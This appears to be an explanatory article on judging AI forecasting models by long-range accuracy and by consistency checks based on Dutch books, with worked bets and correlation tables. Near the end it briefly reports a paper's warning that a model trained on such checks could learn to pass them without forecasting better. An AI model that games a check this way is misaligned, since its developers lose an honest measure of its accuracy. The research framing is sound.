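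These results come from 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries on the list became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give people a fair chance, and they describe the questions as easy and the period as placid. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear war within 25 years at 0.11 on average, and the others put it at 0.18. The specialists scored better because there was no such war, but a single war would have reversed the result.

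The study shows that some forecasts can be informative 25 years ahead. It doesn't give developers a reliable way to recognise them in advance, since expertise helped on one topic but not the other. Models trained only on older text could answer thousands of such questions, which would show more clearly which topics are predictable.

One kind of mistake could be detected before 2022. If a country has a 10% chance of going nuclear in each five-year period, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their forecasts for longer periods by less than this calculation implies. This isn't always an error, because the risk might fall over time, but a person's forecasts for different periods must be consistent with each other.

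### Betting against contradictions

In a consistency check, a developer asks a model several related questions and scores it by how far its answers break the rules of probability. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) does this with questions about the next day's share prices. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and one exists whenever a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other.

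In one example, event A is a small fall in a share's price and event B is a small rise, each of less than one standard deviation. The model gave A a probability of 0.4000 and B a probability of 0.3833. Separately, it gave "A or B" a probability of 0.8167, although the probabilities of A and B add up to only 0.7833. Someone could buy $1 bets on A and on B at the model's prices and sell a $1 bet on "A or B" for a guaranteed profit of about 3 cents.

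| What happens | Bet on A | Bet on B | Bet against "A or B" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6000 | −0.3833 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| B | −0.4000 | +0.6167 | −0.1833 | +0.0334 |
| Neither | −0.4000 | −0.3833 | +0.8167 | +0.0334 |

The guaranteed profit of 3.34 cents measures the contradiction. Because calculating it requires no outcome, a developer can score forecasts about 2046 today.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (ICLR 2025) tested whether models that contradict themselves less are also more accurate. The researchers gave language models groups of related questions covering ten consistency rules and scored their contradictions by a similar betting profit. They compared these scores with the models' Brier scores on resolved questions. In the table, a positive correlation means that models with fewer contradictions forecast better.

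| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| P(A or B) lies between its possible limits | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The usefulness of a check depends heavily on the rule. A model that answers 0.5 to everything satisfies the second rule but breaks the first, since 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. More capable models may also be both more consistent and more accurate without one causing the other. General ability doesn't seem to explain the whole pattern, because errors on a general knowledge test correlated with the Brier scores at only 0.55 and 0.38. But the researchers tested few models and caution that the pattern may not hold for future ones.

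Andrews and Sarkar found an even closer relationship among 15 models, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between contradictions and Brier scores. The models differed little in accuracy, though, with Brier scores ranging from 0.197 to 0.216, while the guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold.

### Consistent and wrong

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent without knowing anything about the world. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%. Her forecasts don't contradict each other, but she will lose every bet.

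Rewarding consistency alone could discourage a model from using evidence. When Andrews and Sarkar told GPT-OSS-120B which company a share belonged to and showed it a news headline, its forecasts became less consistent with each other. A model that ignored the headline might have earned a higher consistency reward.

Removing a contradiction guarantees a small improvement across the related questions as a group, but it can remove only the part of the error that shows up as a contradiction. In the share example, the smallest correction raises the forecasts for A and B by 0.0111 each and lowers the one for "A or B" by the same amount. The sum of the three squared errors then falls by 0.0334² / 3, or about 0.0004, whatever happens to the price. If the true probabilities of A and B were both 0.2, the correction would move those two forecasts further from the truth, and all three would still be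 badly wrong.

Attempts to improve forecasts by making them more consistent have had mixed results. *Consistency Checks* adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove particular contradictions. This made the forecasts more consistent on the targeted rules, but it didn't reliably help with other rules or improve accuracy. The paper warns that a model trained on such checks could learn to pass them without forecasting better, and suggests having a second model search for new questions on which the first will contradict itself.

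Yuan and colleagues trained a model that revises groups of forecasts together, and it improved both consistency and accuracy. The training loss has three parts with roughly equal weights: the Brier score on questions with known outcomes, a penalty for contradictions, and a penalty for moving far from the original forecasts. Only the two penalties applied to the additional questions that software generated around each original one, because those questions had no outcome labels.

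| Method | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% |
| Trained model without the forecaster's reasoning | −2.7% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same event | −6.6% |
| Smallest correction that removes all contradictions | −2.8% |

Making the forecasts consistent by arithmetic alone achieved less than a third of the trained model's improvement, and averaging ten forecasts achieved more than the arithmetic did. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from combining the evidence and reasoning behind several forecasts. The training also used outcomes, so the result doesn't show that contradictions could replace them as labels.

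*Consistency Checks* provides a longer test of consistency scores, with 3,000 checks based on 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Developers can already count a model's contradictions on these questions, and the outcomes will show whether the models with the fewest contradictions were also the most accurate.
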